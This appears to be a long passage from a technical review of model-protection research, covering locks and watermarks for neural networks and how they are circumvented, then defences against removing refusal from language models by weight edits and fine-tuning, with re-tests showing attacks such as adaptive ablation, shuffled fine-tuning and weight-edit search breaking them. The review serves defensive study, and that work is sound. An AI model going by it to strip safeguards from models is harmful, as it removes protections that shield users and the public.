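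LymphNode has this weakness. It adds noise to a network's activations and leaves the network's own weights unchanged, so deleting the noise would restore the original network exactly, without data or training. Fine-tuning recovered only about half of the images because Pei and colleagues assumed an attacker who didn't know how the plug-in worked. They also argue, without measuring it, that pruning the noisy channels would ruin the network because those channels matter most, but a thief who knew how the plug-in worked could remove the noise and keep the channels. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that someone with write access to the parameters could bypass the lock. They designed it for devices whose users can send queries but cannot look inside, and it offers little protection against anyone with white-box access.

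Yan found that fine-tuning only SpanKey's last layer on 50 images worked as well as retraining the whole network, even though the key affects the network throughout its training. Without the key, the earlier layers still produced useful features, and the rejection came mainly from the last layer. The key did leave some trace in the early layers, since a new classifier built on the first layer's output alone scored 58.8%, less than a network trained from scratch.

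The separate "reject" answer is part of the reason SpanKey reduces accuracy so little for its users. Yan also tried a version without it, training the CIFAR-10 network to be as uncertain as possible when the key was wrong. This interfered with ordinary classification, and accuracy fell to 79% with the right key but was still 64% with a wrong one. The rejection method that interferes least with normal classification also seems to be the easiest to remove.

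Deep-Lock encrypts all the stored weights, so there is no separate check to remove, and the weights are unusable without the key. However, the device must decrypt them for every query. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, Deep-Lock doubled the size of a VGG-19 network and raised the time to process 1,000 images from 0.86 to 3.46 seconds, while EdgePro took 1.83 seconds.

Deep-Lock has weak points of its own. Alam and colleagues assume that a security chip protects the master key, but the processor must still have the true weights at the moment it uses them, and someone able to watch the memory of a running device might collect them. The scrambling is also simple enough to reverse where the thief knows the answer:

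k = S⁻¹(w') ⊕ w

Anyone who knows an original weight in a model locked with Deep-Lock can compute that weight's key. This could matter if a firm builds its product on a public model and leaves some weights unchanged. Deep-Lock uses a table from a standard cipher, but that alone does not give it a cryptographic guarantee.

### Watermarks that the owner reads from the weights

An owner who can't prevent the theft of a network may still want to prove it with a watermark. Some watermarks can be checked from outputs alone, such as prearranged answers to fifty secret images. White-box watermarks are in the weights or activations, so the owner needs access to the suspect network's internals, perhaps through a court, after its outputs have raised suspicion.

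In one of the earliest schemes, which Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, the owner averages the weights of one layer into a list w and multiplies it by each row of a secret grid. Each positive result counts as a 1 and any other result as a 0. During training, an extra penalty adjusts the weights until these digits match the owner's message. If w is (3, 1) and the secret rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 2), the results are 3 − 1 = 2 and −3 + 2 = −1, so the digits are 1 and 0. To check a suspect network, the owner repeats the calculation and counts the wrong digits. In an unrelated network, about half will be wrong.

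An owner can also use a passport to prove ownership, by showing that the network responds to a particular secret. Tan, Wong and Chan (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Intellectual Property Rights Protection*, adapted the idea to recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each word to the next. Their key is a sequence of words, from which the network computes a gate, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the hidden state at every step. The right key gives values close to 1, which leave the hidden state almost unchanged, while a wrong key gives smaller values that disrupt it. A translation network scored 29.2 with the right key and 13.6 with wrong ones on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones.

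Tan and colleagues also trained the network to work normally with the gate switched off, so customers never need the key and the owner can keep it for an ownership dispute. As a second proof of ownership, the signs of the first hidden state that the key produces encode a message, one bit per unit, so a network with 1,000 units can hold 125 characters. They report that this signature survived attempts to overwrite the key.

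### Splitting neurons

A reader of this kind works only if the weights are in the expected positions. Function-preserving rewiring exploits this by changing the order or number of neurons without changing the network's outputs. In the small example, swapping the two neurons that the weights belong to turns (3, 1) into (1, 3). The products become −2 and 5, and the message changes from 10 to 01, so both digits are wrong even though the network behaves exactly as before.

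Changing the number of neurons does more damage. Suppose a neuron has activation a and passes it on with an outgoing weight of 3, so it contributes 3a to the next layer. An attacker can replace it with two copies that have the same incoming weights as the original, and outgoing weights of 1 and 2. Together they contribute

1a + 2a = 3a

and the next layer gets the same input as before. The attacker can also add a pair of new neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of +1 and −1, which contribute a − a = 0. In either case the layer has more neurons than the owner's secret grid has columns, so the owner can't even carry out the multiplication.

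Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, turned these tricks into a general attack. (The lead author is not the Yan who designed SpanKey.) Exact copies would be easy to spot, so the attack disguises them. For example, it can multiply the second copy's incoming weights by 4 and divide its outgoing weight by 4. If the neurons replace negative values with zero, that copy now has activation 4a and an outgoing weight of 0.5, and the total is still a + 0.5 × 4a = 3a. The attack also shuffles the neurons and repeats the process in neighbouring layers. New neurons in one layer give the copies in the next layer extra random incoming weights, which make the copies look unrelated but whose effects cancel out.

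The team tested the attack on nine published schemes: five that keep the watermark in the weights, two that keep it in activations and two that use passports. The networks classified images, generated them or wrote captions for them. Every network performed exactly as well after the attack as before. An image classifier with Uchida's watermark, for example, scored 91.55% both times. The attacker needed no data, no training and no knowledge of the watermark. Earlier attacks all needed at least one of these or damaged the network. Pruning, for instance, reduced the network's accuracy because it had to delete so much to erase a white-box watermark.

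Eight of the nine verification procedures could not run on the altered networks because they could not handle a layer of the wrong size. The designers might be able to fix this easily, so Yan and colleagues added a repair step that deletes the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer has its original size. The procedures then ran, but they mostly read too many digits wrong to establish ownership. In most cases, the attack achieved this with fewer than 5% extra neurons.

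The attack leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so it can't open a lock or erase a watermark that depends only on outputs. An owner who puts one watermark in the weights and another in the outputs would lose only the one in the weights. Yan and colleagues also tried to reverse the attack by deleting the extra neurons, but they could recover the watermark only if the defender still had the original network for comparison.

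### Finding the copies again

*Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) gives a more optimistic answer. The attacker has to keep the model's outputs the same, which restricts what the extra neurons can do. Copies of a neuron may have very different weights, but their activations must rise and fall together.

Their method, CANON, runs the altered network on a set of probe inputs and records which channels respond to which probes. It groups channels that respond to the same ones, then checks whether their activations are proportional. If channel j always responds α_j times as strongly as a chosen representative of its group, then one channel can replace the whole group, with the outgoing weight

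w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + …

The disguised copies above have activations a and 4a and outgoing weights 1 and 0.5, so w = 1 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, the original weight. The cancelling pair has w = 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so CANON deletes both.

This is harder in networks whose layers form branches. In a ResNet, a layer's output goes to the next layer and also skips ahead, where the network adds it to a later result. The two must have the same number of channels in the same order. CANON therefore first maps how all the network's layers connect. When it merges channels in one place, it adjusts every later layer that uses them and gives the same channel layout to branches that join. It deletes a group of channels only if the group's combined weight is close to zero in every layer that takes input from it.

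Jiang and colleagues tested four image networks, ResNet-18, EfficientNet, InceptionV3 and DenseNet, with the same nine watermarking schemes. They attacked the networks with neurons that had no effect, groups of neurons that cancelled each other out, split neurons, and combinations of these. They also extended the original attack so that it worked consistently across branches. They report that CANON succeeded in 100% of cases, with no loss of accuracy.

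A recovery counts as a success if the watermarked weights match those of the original network, apart from the order of the channels and, optionally, their scale, or if a set fraction of the lost watermark score comes back. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't mean that every digit of every message was recovered. CANON can clean up a network without the original, but both tests of success require it. That is a mild requirement, since an owner in a dispute will normally have kept a copy, and may need one anyway to put the channels back in order before reading the watermark.

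The other assumptions limit where the method applies. The owner must be able to trace how data flows through the network and run it on probe inputs. CANON rewrites only convolutional and fully connected layers, and does not carry its changes through attention or layer normalisation, which are basic parts of a transformer. The results therefore provide little evidence about language models. All the experiments used MNIST, which is a very easy task for networks of this size. Jiang and colleagues chose it to separate the effects of structure from those of the data, which is reasonable for a method that depends on wiring. However, recovery from networks trained on harder data has yet to be shown.

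An attacker who knows about CANON could also accept some change in the model's outputs. Changing each copy slightly differently, or fine-tuning a little after the split, would make the activations no longer exactly proportional. But CANON tolerates small deviations, so the changes would have to be large enough to exceed its tolerance, and the attacker would again lose accuracy or need training data.

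## Can refusal be made to survive a weight edit?

A watermark's owner can repair a stolen network after an attack, because they need to read the mark only once, when there is a dispute. A developer who releases a language model can't repair the copy an attacker edits and keeps running, so refusal has to survive the edit itself.

The standard edit works because refusal depends mostly on one direction, which anyone can estimate from two averages. Developers can defend against it by training the model to refuse in ways that don't depend on a single direction, or by making the estimate inaccurate. Both approaches have greatly reduced attack success in tests, in one case from 92.5% to 0.2%. But nearly all of these results come from the people who designed the defences, and the defences have mostly done worse in tests with other attacks.

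### Spreading the refusal signal

A typical chat model refuses briefly and in nearly the same words every time. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Harethah Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspect that this habit concentrates refusal in one place, where it is easy to find and remove. They trained models to give longer refusals that begin with a neutral overview of the topic, then decline the request, then explain the ethical reasons. When asked how to fake email addresses for phishing, a model trained this way explains what email spoofing is, declines to give techniques, and describes the harm phishing does.

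The training is ordinary fine-tuning and does not use the refusal direction. GPT-4o wrote extended refusals for 4,289 harmful requests, and the researchers mixed these with 5,711 ordinary instructions and their answers. They then removed the refusal direction from the weights of the original and retrained models. The table shows the percentage of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the edit.

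| Model | Original | With extended refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 → 20.7 | 100.0 → 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100.0 → 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100.0 → 96.7 |

The retrained models lost at most 9.1 percentage points, while the originals lost about 80.

Spreading refusal over more dimensions protects it only if the signal varies between requests or between positions in the text. Suppose harmless requests give the activation (0, 0) and every harmful request gives (2, 2). The estimated direction is (0.71, 0.71), and removing it from (2, 2) leaves (0, 0), so the signal is gone even though it used both dimensions. Now suppose half of the harmful requests give (4, 0) and the other half (0, 4). The average is still (2, 2), so the estimated direction is the same, but removing it from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), which a later layer can still distinguish from a harmless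 request. Extended refusals may make the signal vary between positions, because the model declines several sentences into its reply, well after the position where attackers usually estimate the direction.

Abu Shairah and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that the signal spread. The edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 38% in the original Qwen2.5 1.5B, but by only 13% in the retrained version. The edit also did more damage to two of the three retrained models, which suggests that refusal had become harder to separate from general ability. For example, it lowered the retrained 1.5B model's MMLU score from 59.6% to 54.4%.

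The effect may be smaller than reported, for two reasons. First, the judge labelled replies only as safe or unsafe, so an edited model that gave the neutral overview and then neither refused nor helped would count as refusing. A second judge gave similar figures, but it was also a safety classifier. Second, the researchers compared their models with the originals, not with models trained on the same harmful requests paired with short refusals, so some of the gain may have come from the additional refusal training rather than the longer replies.

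### Training while the direction is missing

A more direct method is to remove the refusal direction during training and reward the model for refusing anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, call their version ReFAT. It came out of a study of jailbreak prompts, which found that four quite different kinds of jailbreak all reduced the activations' component along the refusal direction. Restoring that component mostly stopped the jailbreaks from working. Removing the direction could therefore stand in for many attacks at once, and it takes far less computation than searching for new jailbreaks throughout training.

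Every four training steps, ReFAT estimates the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. For a harmful request x and a refusal y, the training then minimises

−p log P(y | x, direction removed) − (1 − p) log P(y | x)

where p sets how often the direction is missing. On harmless requests, the model learns to give helpful answers with its activations left alone. After training, people run the model normally, without any removal.

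When the direction is missing, the model can lower this loss only by producing the refusal some other way. If the replacement becomes strong enough to show up in the averages, the next estimate will include it and training will remove it too. In principle, refusal should then have no single direction that an attacker can find by averaging.

The table shows how often removing the direction led to a harmful answer, averaged over three automatic judges. The middle column is for models trained on the same examples without any removal.

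| Model | Original | Plain refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Adding more refusal examples made almost no difference on Llama-3 but accounted for most of the improvement on Gemma, so the comparison missing from the work on extended refusals matters. MMLU scores changed by less than a point in all three ReFAT models.

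The edit still had a visible effect on the ReFAT models. When asked how to steal someone's identity, the edited ReFAT version of Llama-3 began cheerfully with "The old 'don't do this' alert!" before declining. After the same edit, Llama-3 without ReFAT also began in a friendly tone, but then gave the steps. ReFAT worked less well against some prompts that made the model reply in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating the direction from a wider range of languages and styles.

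Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, use chance to decide where the direction goes missing. (The lead author is not the Xie of *SORRY-Bench*.) In their method, DeepRefusal, the activation h at layer l and token t becomes

h_new = h − Q × M × (r·h) r

Q is 1 or 0 with equal probability for each layer, and M is 1 or 0 with equal probability for each token within a layer. The direction is therefore removed at about a quarter of the layer and token combinations, in a new pattern each time, and the model has to learn to refuse using what is left. Some training replies also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, after which the model must still refuse. This is meant to stop prefilling, in which an attacker writes the start of the model's reply.

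DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of refusal-direction removal from 92.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 78.9% to 0.0% on Gemma-7B, but only from 90.4% to 36.9% on Llama-2-7B. The 36.9% came from removing a direction estimated from the trained Llama-2 model. When Xie and colleagues instead removed the original model's refusal direction from the trained model, the attack never worked. The training seems to have partly moved refusal to a new direction, which the attacker could find by measuring again. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites a similar finding from another 7-billion-parameter model, in which safety training against attacks moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions.

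The two methods differ in whether they keep updating the direction. ReFAT updates it throughout training. When Xie and colleagues tried this, removal still succeeded 75.8% of the time, compared with 0.2% when they fixed the direction in advance. They found that the updated directions were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal, so the training may have been removing the wrong direction. It isn't clear why ReFAT didn't have the same problem.

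The amount of removal also matters a great deal. In this series of tests on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time when Q and M were each 1 with probability 0.3, 3.3% of the time at 0.5, and never at 1. But the share of harmless requests that sound dangerous and were refused rose from 23.5% to 28.5% and then to 49.5%. A developer who wants a wide safety margin would have to accept a model that refuses about half of these requests.

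Without the harmful openings in its training data, the model still withstood removal of the direction every time, but prefilling succeeded 83.7% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the openings were included. So even within one method, the two kinds of training protected against different attacks.

### Hiding the direction

Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, edits a finished model to make its refusal direction harder to find. The simplest version changes each grid of weights W that writes to the residual stream to

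W' = W − r rᵀW + a rᵀW

The first two terms are the same edit an attacker would make to remove refusal. The third writes the same amount along a random vector a, called an alias. The alias would not trigger refusal in later layers, so Truong also changes the weights that read from the stream. For each of these, Truong compares activations recorded before and after the first edit and calculates the small correction that best restores what the layer used to receive.

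The restoration is only approximate. If part of the network outputs (2, 1), with r = (0.6, 0.8) and a = (−0.8, 0.6), the output has a component of 2 along r and −1 along a. The edit moves the 2 onto a, where it adds to the −1, leaving 0 along r and 1 along a. A later layer that reads the component along a receives only this sum, so it can't separate the refusal signal from what was already there. In a model with thousands of dimensions, a random alias overlaps much less with any one existing signal, but the edit still adds some noise to everything downstream.

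The table gives Truong's results against the standard attack, which removes one direction from the weights. The refusal score is not a percentage and can be negative.

| Model | Refusal score before attack | Refusal score after attack | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unprotected | 10.0 | 5.7 | 70.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, aliases | 10.2 | 7.8 | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, unprotected | 7.1 | −16.0 | 56.2% | 74.1% |
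| Gemma-2-9B, aliases | 7.2 | −1.3 | 33.6% | 69.3% |

After the attack, the models with aliases scored higher than the unprotected ones by 2.16 points on Llama and 14.70 on Gemma, but these gains are hard to interpret. If the score is the log-odds of a refusal opening, as in the Arditi study, the unprotected Llama still strongly favoured refusing after the attack. Arditi and colleagues had removed refusal from the same model without difficulty, so Truong's version of the attack was probably weak, and resisting it slightly better is only a small achievement. On Gemma the attack clearly worked, and the aliases reversed most of its effect. But the protected model's score of −1.3 would still mean odds of nearly 4 to 1 against a refusal opening, and that model had lost about two fifths of its arithmetic score before the attack.

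Truong tested only this one attack and acknowledges that repeated searches or more sophisticated ways of finding the signal might get past the aliases. The refusal signal has to stay in the network in some form for later layers to use it. Developers also have to apply the method before they first release the model, because anyone who already has the unprotected weights can edit those.

### Misdirecting the search

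Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, leave refusal where it is and add a second, stronger signal for the attacker to find. (The decoys mislead the attacker's measurements, not the user, unlike defences that train a model to give false answers once its refusals are gone.) They choose neurons that contribute little to the model and rewrite their weights. Each of these neurons now reads the component a of its input along the refusal direction, and writes along a decoy direction u at right angles to it. Its output is

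s × βa² × σ(βa) × u

where s and β are positive constants and σ squeezes its input to between 0 and 1. The last factor acts as a gate. With both constants set to 1, an input with a = 4 gives a decoy of size 15.7, while a = 1 gives 0.73 and a = −2 gives 0.48. Harmful requests, which have a large component along the refusal direction, therefore produce much larger decoys than harmless ones do.

Suppose the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by 3 along the refusal direction and by 30 along the decoy. The attacker's estimate is (3, 30) scaled to length one, or about (0.1, 0.995). Its cosine with the true refusal direction is only 0.1, so deleting the estimated direction removes just 1% of the refusal signal's squared length. The edit deletes the decoy instead, and the model still refuses.

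Muhamed and colleagues prove a more general result for an attacker who collects many differences between harmful and harmless activations and removes the k strongest patterns among them. The overlap between what the attacker removes and the true refusal signal satisfies

overlap ≤ (strength of refusal in the data) / (strength of the k-th strongest pattern)

An overlap of 0 means that the attacker removes none of refusal, while a bound of 1 or more does not rule out removing all of it. For k = 1, the bound in the example is 3/30.1, or about 0.1. But a single decoy makes only one pattern strong, so an attacker who removes two patterns could remove the decoy first and refusal second, unless there is another strong decoy that varies independently of the first.

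Adding decoys makes each one weaker if their total strength is limited. A total strength of B, shared equally among k decoys, gives each a strength of B/√k, so a total of 40 allows one decoy of strength 40 or sixteen of strength 10. The tests showed this trade-off between number and strength. When the neurons all read the same direction, attack success rose from 4% when the attacker removed one direction to 39% when the attacker removed sixteen. In a separate test, dividing the neurons into four groups that read slightly different directions improved protection against large removals but raised the success of removing a single direction from 10% to 27%.

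The bound also applies only to one fixed set of measurements, so it gives no guarantee against someone who repeatedly removes a direction and measures the model again.

To choose the decoy directions, the researchers adjust them step by step while keeping the rest of the model frozen. The quantity they minimise has four parts:

L = L_refuse + L_retain + λ L_confuse + L_first

L_refuse is small when the model refuses harmful requests, and L_retain is small when its answers to harmless ones match the original model's. To compute L_confuse, the program attacks the current model and measures how much its outputs change, so a low value means the attack had little effect. L_first favours replies that start with a refusal, because otherwise the model could learn to begin with "Sure" and refuse later. Each run needs 256 example requests and takes about two minutes on one data-centre processor.

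The full method cut the success rate of removing the direction from 85% to 1.8% on Llama-3-8B, and kept it at or below 8% on five other models. The optimisation was essential, because the success rate was still 72.3% with random decoys and 43.2% without L_confuse.

### The same defences under stronger attacks

Muhamed and colleagues also tested their decoys and several older defences against two harder attacks on Llama-3-8B. One was an automated search through 200 possible weight edits. The other was an adaptive attack that repeatedly measured and removed directions, for up to eight rounds. The table includes two defences, circuit breakers and RepBend, that retrain the model to alter its activations on harmful requests. The last three columns give attack success rates in percent.

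| Defence | Harmless requests answered (%) | Direction removed | Search over weight edits | Adaptive attack, worst round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 | – |
| ReFAT | 60.4 | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 |
| Circuit breakers | 95.6 | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| RepBend | 98.4 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 91.6 | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The adaptive attack succeeded more than half the time against every defence in the table. Against the decoys, the attack success rate rose from 1.8% to 65%. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 65% is for a version with eight groups of decoys and comes from one judge instead of three, but the rise is too large for these differences to explain much of it. The attack also damaged the models somewhat. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.8 out of 10 in a test of conversation, down from 7.4 before the attack, and ReFAT's score fell to 4.0.

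ReFAT's results are the most uneven. It withstood removal of the direction from its activations almost as well as the decoys, but the search over weight edits succeeded nearly as often as with no defence. The ReFAT model also answered only 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while Yu and colleagues had reported 98%. Muhamed and colleagues used a publicly released copy, which may differ from the model in the original study, and Yu and colleagues had included similar requests in their training data. RepBend did by far the best against the search. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that its training spreads refusal across many weights, which makes it harder to edit out than a few rewritten neurons.

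Comparing percentages between the original papers is risky. The unprotected Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 53.3% in the ReFAT study, 92.5% in the DeepRefusal study and 85.1% here, although all three removed a refusal direction from the same model. The studies used different requests, judges and versions of the attack, so a defence that leaves a 10% attack success rate in one isn't necessarily worse than a defence that leaves 2% in another.

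None of the papers proposing these defences reports a test against the optimised edits that need no direction. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* warns that defences built around estimating a direction may lose their value if removal no longer relies on one. Aliases and decoys seem most exposed, because they work by spoiling the estimate. Extended refusals, ReFAT and DeepRefusal at least try to change how the model refuses.

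### An independent test

Drew Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested two defences they had not designed, decoys and training against ablation. They used harmless material, teaching Qwen3-8B made-up facts about who directed which film and training it to refuse questions about those facts.

The researchers fitted decoys to the model 12 times from different random starting points. Only five of the resulting models passed the initial checks for proper refusal and resistance to attack. The researchers then used optimisation to look for a weight edit that would remove refusal from these five, and succeeded every time. The models refused at least 98.6% of the questions before the edit and at most 3.1% afterwards.

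The edited models didn't fully recover their usefulness. They named the right director for between 0% and 46% of the test questions, compared with 57% to 61% for refusal-trained models without decoys. But when the researchers gave them four candidates, the edited models ranked the right one first at least 94% of the time, so most of the knowledge remained. The decoys may have made the answers harder to retrieve, or the edit may have damaged the model. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, partly because the researchers had optimised the edit to remove refusals, not to recover the answers.

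In a second experiment, Proud and Fram compared plain refusal training with a method inspired by ReFAT that removed the refusal direction in nearly every layer during training. They trained three models each way. A limited search for a weight edit eliminated refusal in the plain models, but the models trained against ablation kept between 88.8% and 99.9% of their refusals. This supports the main claim for ReFAT, though the test favoured the defence because the attack was similar to the ablation used in training.

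Then the researchers fine-tuned all six models to answer. By the first measurement, after eight training steps, refusal had fallen to 20% or less in every model, and the replies were still coherent. Because nobody measured earlier, the models trained against ablation may have kept refusing for a few steps longer than the plain ones. Eight steps is so little work that this difference would hardly matter to an attacker.

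These tests used one model and one narrow subject, and refusals learned from a small set of film questions may be easier to remove than a developer's full safety training. They are still the best available check on whether such defences work when other researchers use them. They also covered fine-tuning, which Xie and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues had explicitly excluded from theirs.

### Why protection against one attack doesn't carry over

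ReFAT fails under fine-tuning because it trains the model to refuse only in its normal state and with one direction removed. It does not train the model to keep refusing after fine-tuning has moved its weights a short way towards compliance. DeepRefusal showed the same problem on a smaller scale, resisting ablation but not prefilling until its training included prefilling. Conversely, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* cites tests in which ablation still removed refusal from models hardened against fine-tuning.

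Attackers can pick whichever method works, so the useful figure for a defence is its result against the best available attack, not the one it was built for. In the tests on Llama-3-8B, ReFAT's figure is therefore 85.3%, not 4.4%. For the decoys it is 65% at best, and the experience of Proud and Fram suggests it could be close to 100%.

A defence that stops only the standard edit could still deter people who run a ready-made tool once and give up when it fails. It would do much less to stop edited models from spreading, because one person who finds an edit that works can upload the edited model for everyone else.

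## Do defences against fine-tuning hold?

Proud and Fram found that a model that keeps refusing after a weight edit can still lose most of its refusals within eight steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is also cheap. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, broke the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI.

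Each step of fine-tuning changes the weights θ to

θ_new = θ − η g

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the loss on the attacker's examples rises as each weight rises, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The developer controls only the starting weights, because the attacker chooses the examples, η and the number of steps. Researchers have looked for starting weights that make a model tamper-resistant, meaning that its safeguards survive deliberate changes to the weights. Their early results looked strong, but most of the protection disappeared when other researchers varied the attack.

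### Turning harmful activations into noise

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse but largely leaves in place the internal activations from which it could compose a harmful answer. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, argue that this is why fine-tuning brings harmful behaviour back so quickly. Their method, often called RepNoise, tries to remove the information itself. It minimises

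L = L_harmless + α L_noise − β L_harmful

L_harmless is the usual prediction loss on harmless text, and minimising it keeps the model useful. L_harmful is the loss on harmful answers, and its minus sign makes the model worse at predicting them as it trains. L_noise measures how much each layer's activations for harmful text differ from random noise. If those activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the request, so later layers couldn't use them to build an answer.

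Rosati and colleagues tested RepNoise on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model, using a classifier that scores replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to between 0.72 and 0.74, depending on the learning rate. With RepNoise, the score reached only 0.12 or 0.13. Without the noise term, it rose to at least 0.70, so the noise term accounted for nearly all of the protection. Extra refusal training gave no protection.

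One of the study's controls shows a weakness in this kind of score. A network that started with random weights, and so had no prior knowledge, scored 0.82 to 0.86 after training on the same 10,000 examples. This was higher than the real chat model scored after the same attack. The random network had learned to imitate harmful text, and the classifier did not distinguish this from competence.

### Training against simulated attacks

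Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, with a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They used it mainly to protect unlearning, which removes a chosen piece of knowledge or skill from a trained model.

TAR starts with a step similar to RepNoise, which pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random vectors. It then repeatedly simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model on hazardous text for up to 64 steps, measures the result, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The training minimises

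λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and the average is over several attacks. L_TR is low when the attack has failed. L_retain is low when the model still predicts harmless text well and its activations on that text have hardly moved. Tracing how every step of an attack depends on the starting weights would take too much computing, so TAR measures the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

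The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to keep the attacker's loss high, the loss jumped in the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They had more success training the model to have high entropy after an attack, meaning that it spreads its probability evenly over possible next tokens. Its entropy then stayed high throughout the simulated attack.

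The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The hazardous questions are multiple-choice questions on related expert knowledge, and guessing scores 25%. The last column is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks. RMU is an earlier unlearning method.

| Subject | Version | Other knowledge (%) | Hazardous questions before attack (%) | After attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
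| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security | RMU | 67.6 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8 | 29.5 | 42.2 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

This result was striking in 2024 because fine-tuning had undone nearly all of RMU's effect. But TAR lowered the model's scores on other academic subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. It was also much less effective at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. Even before any attack, TAR had lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

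TAR's protection depended on which attacks its training included. An attack that trained an early version on harmless text and then on biosecurity text raised its accuracy on the hazardous questions to 58.7%. Adding such attacks to TAR's training lowered that to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses, but developers can patch only those found before release.

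### Making the attack ruin the model

SEAM, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, allows the attacker to make progress but tries to make the progress useless. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful examples and g_b the gradient on ordinary ones. A small step that lowers the harmful loss changes the ordinary loss by about

−η (g_h · g_b)

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, g_h · g_b is negative and the ordinary loss goes up. For example, let g_b = (1, 0), g_h = (−0.6, 0.8) and η = 0.1. The step lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 and raises the ordinary loss by about 0.06, so the model gets worse at ordinary tasks as it gets better at giving harmful answers.

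SEAM trains for this by minimising

L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β cos(g_h, g_b)

The cosine is −1 when the gradients are exactly opposed. L_unlearn makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage in the process. L_refuse teaches the model to refuse. Computing how the cosine changes with the weights would need second derivatives, which take too much computation for a large model. Wang and colleagues estimate them by shifting the weights slightly and measuring how the gradients change.

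SEAM itself lowered Llama-2 7B's average on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues built the defence with seven categories of harmful request and attacked it with seven others. At the highest learning rate, the undefended model reached a harmfulness score of 77.5% and kept a general score of 48.9%. The same attack broke the SEAM model, leaving it with a harmfulness score of zero and a general score of 26.6%.

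The gentlest attack in that experiment did better, leaving the SEAM model with a harmfulness score of 11.7% and a general score of 49.7%. Elsewhere in the study, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score is above 10% and its general score is above 30%, so by that rule this attack narrowly succeeded.

One obvious way to get round SEAM is to train on harmful and ordinary examples together, so that the ordinary ones repair the damage. When a fifth of the examples were harmful, the SEAM model kept its general ability and had a harmfulness score of only 9.5%, against 76.6% for the undefended model. This result is encouraging, but Wang and colleagues leave to future work attacks designed to teach the model one harmful task while protecting its other abilities, which is what a determined attacker would want.

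### The same attacks, run again

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the original attacks on the published RepNoise and TAR models. Small changes to the attacks were often enough to break the defences.

When Qi and colleagues tested RepNoise, they changed only the order of the training examples. The original test code always used the same order and had no other source of randomness, so every run gave the same result (Qi et al., 2024 preprint). They shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most successful of the five runs made the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. An attacker could therefore break the defence by repeating the attack a few times, shuffling the examples each time, and keeping the best result.

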